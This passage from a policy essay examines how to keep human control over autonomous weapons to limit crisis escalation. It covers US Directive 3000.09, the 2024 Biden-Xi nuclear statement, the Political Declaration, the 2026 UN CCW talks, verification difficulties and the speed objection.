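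It would be safer to allow automatic fire against anything but incoming missiles and shells only on a separate order from a named person, whatever the alert level. Commanders might prefer the convenience of requiring human approval at low alert levels and allowing automatic fire at high ones, but this would recreate the problem of 1962, when an alert procedure put nuclear missiles on the fighters that went to escort Maultsby. A president who raised the alert to send a signal would also, perhaps unknowingly, be allowing machines to fire without human approval. The drawback of a separate order is that it adds one more decision at a busy time.

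### American policy and shared declarations

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or request new instructions. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases.

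The review addresses the second condition, since senior civilians learn what a weapon does before anyone uses it. But it takes place years before any crisis, so the reviewers cannot know which border the weapon will be deployed on.

In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The 2023 text may therefore already be out of date. The same month, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means is an obstacle to any such rule, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions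 Don't Need an Overhaul*.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is one sentence long, has no means of enforcement, and doesn't cover the warning systems and alert procedures that shape what a leader believes when he decides. Both sides gave up almost nothing to make it. It is useful because officials in either country can cite it against a proposal to automate that decision.

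The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is broader. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Its signatories pledge to test military AI thoroughly, train its users, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version states endorsed in November left this out.

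### The UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the 1996 landmine protocol. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has drafted elements of a possible agreement in its *Rolling text* (2025), which includes several of the limits discussed above. Under this draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and be able to deactivate a weapon in time. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, including by learning during use, without human intervention.

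Experts revised the draft further in 2026. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross supported the July version as a basis for a treaty, but objected that it did not ban weapons that target people. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. At a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia's delegate said that states should choose their own forms of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

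The conference ended on 21 November 2026. Countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, to be ready by 2028, but not to make it binding (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Decisions need consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block them. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). In December 2026 there was still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons.

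Even a strong treaty on these lines would solve only part of the escalation problem, because its main purpose is to make weapons comply with the laws of war, which protect civilians and restrict cruelty. A machine could obey those laws and still sink a warship that both governments wanted left alone. Its limits on area, duration and number would still help in a crisis, because they reduce what a machine can do before leaders find out.

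### Verification and speed

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement needed no inspectors, because each crew could see and photograph what the other ship did. Nobody can see from outside whether a drone needs human approval to fire, and a software update could change this overnight. Inspectors who read the code would also learn how to defeat the weapon, so governments are unlikely to let them in. It is easier to make rules about visible conduct, such as how close an unmanned vessel may come and whether it may aim a radar. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement.

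The second objection is that a side that limits its machines will lose to a faster one. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

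The strength of this objection depends on the target. Suppose a person needs 40 seconds to approve a shot. A missile at 600 knots, detected 10 nautical miles away, arrives in 60 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds to stop it. An unmanned boat at 30 knots needs 20 minutes to cover the same distance, so human approval uses little of the defender's available time. Most incidents that have worried leaders involved aircraft and ships that were minutes rather than seconds away.

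The objection to a cap on engagements is also stronger if the opponent has already decided to attack, because the cap is then only a handicap, and a fast first strike might destroy the force that observes it. If the opponent's machines are only returning fire, the cap ends the exchange. A commander on the spot usually cannot tell which opponent he faces and will tend to prepare for the worse one. Leaders can ease that choice by keeping the forces they most fear losing further back, where a minute's delay does not decide whether they survive.
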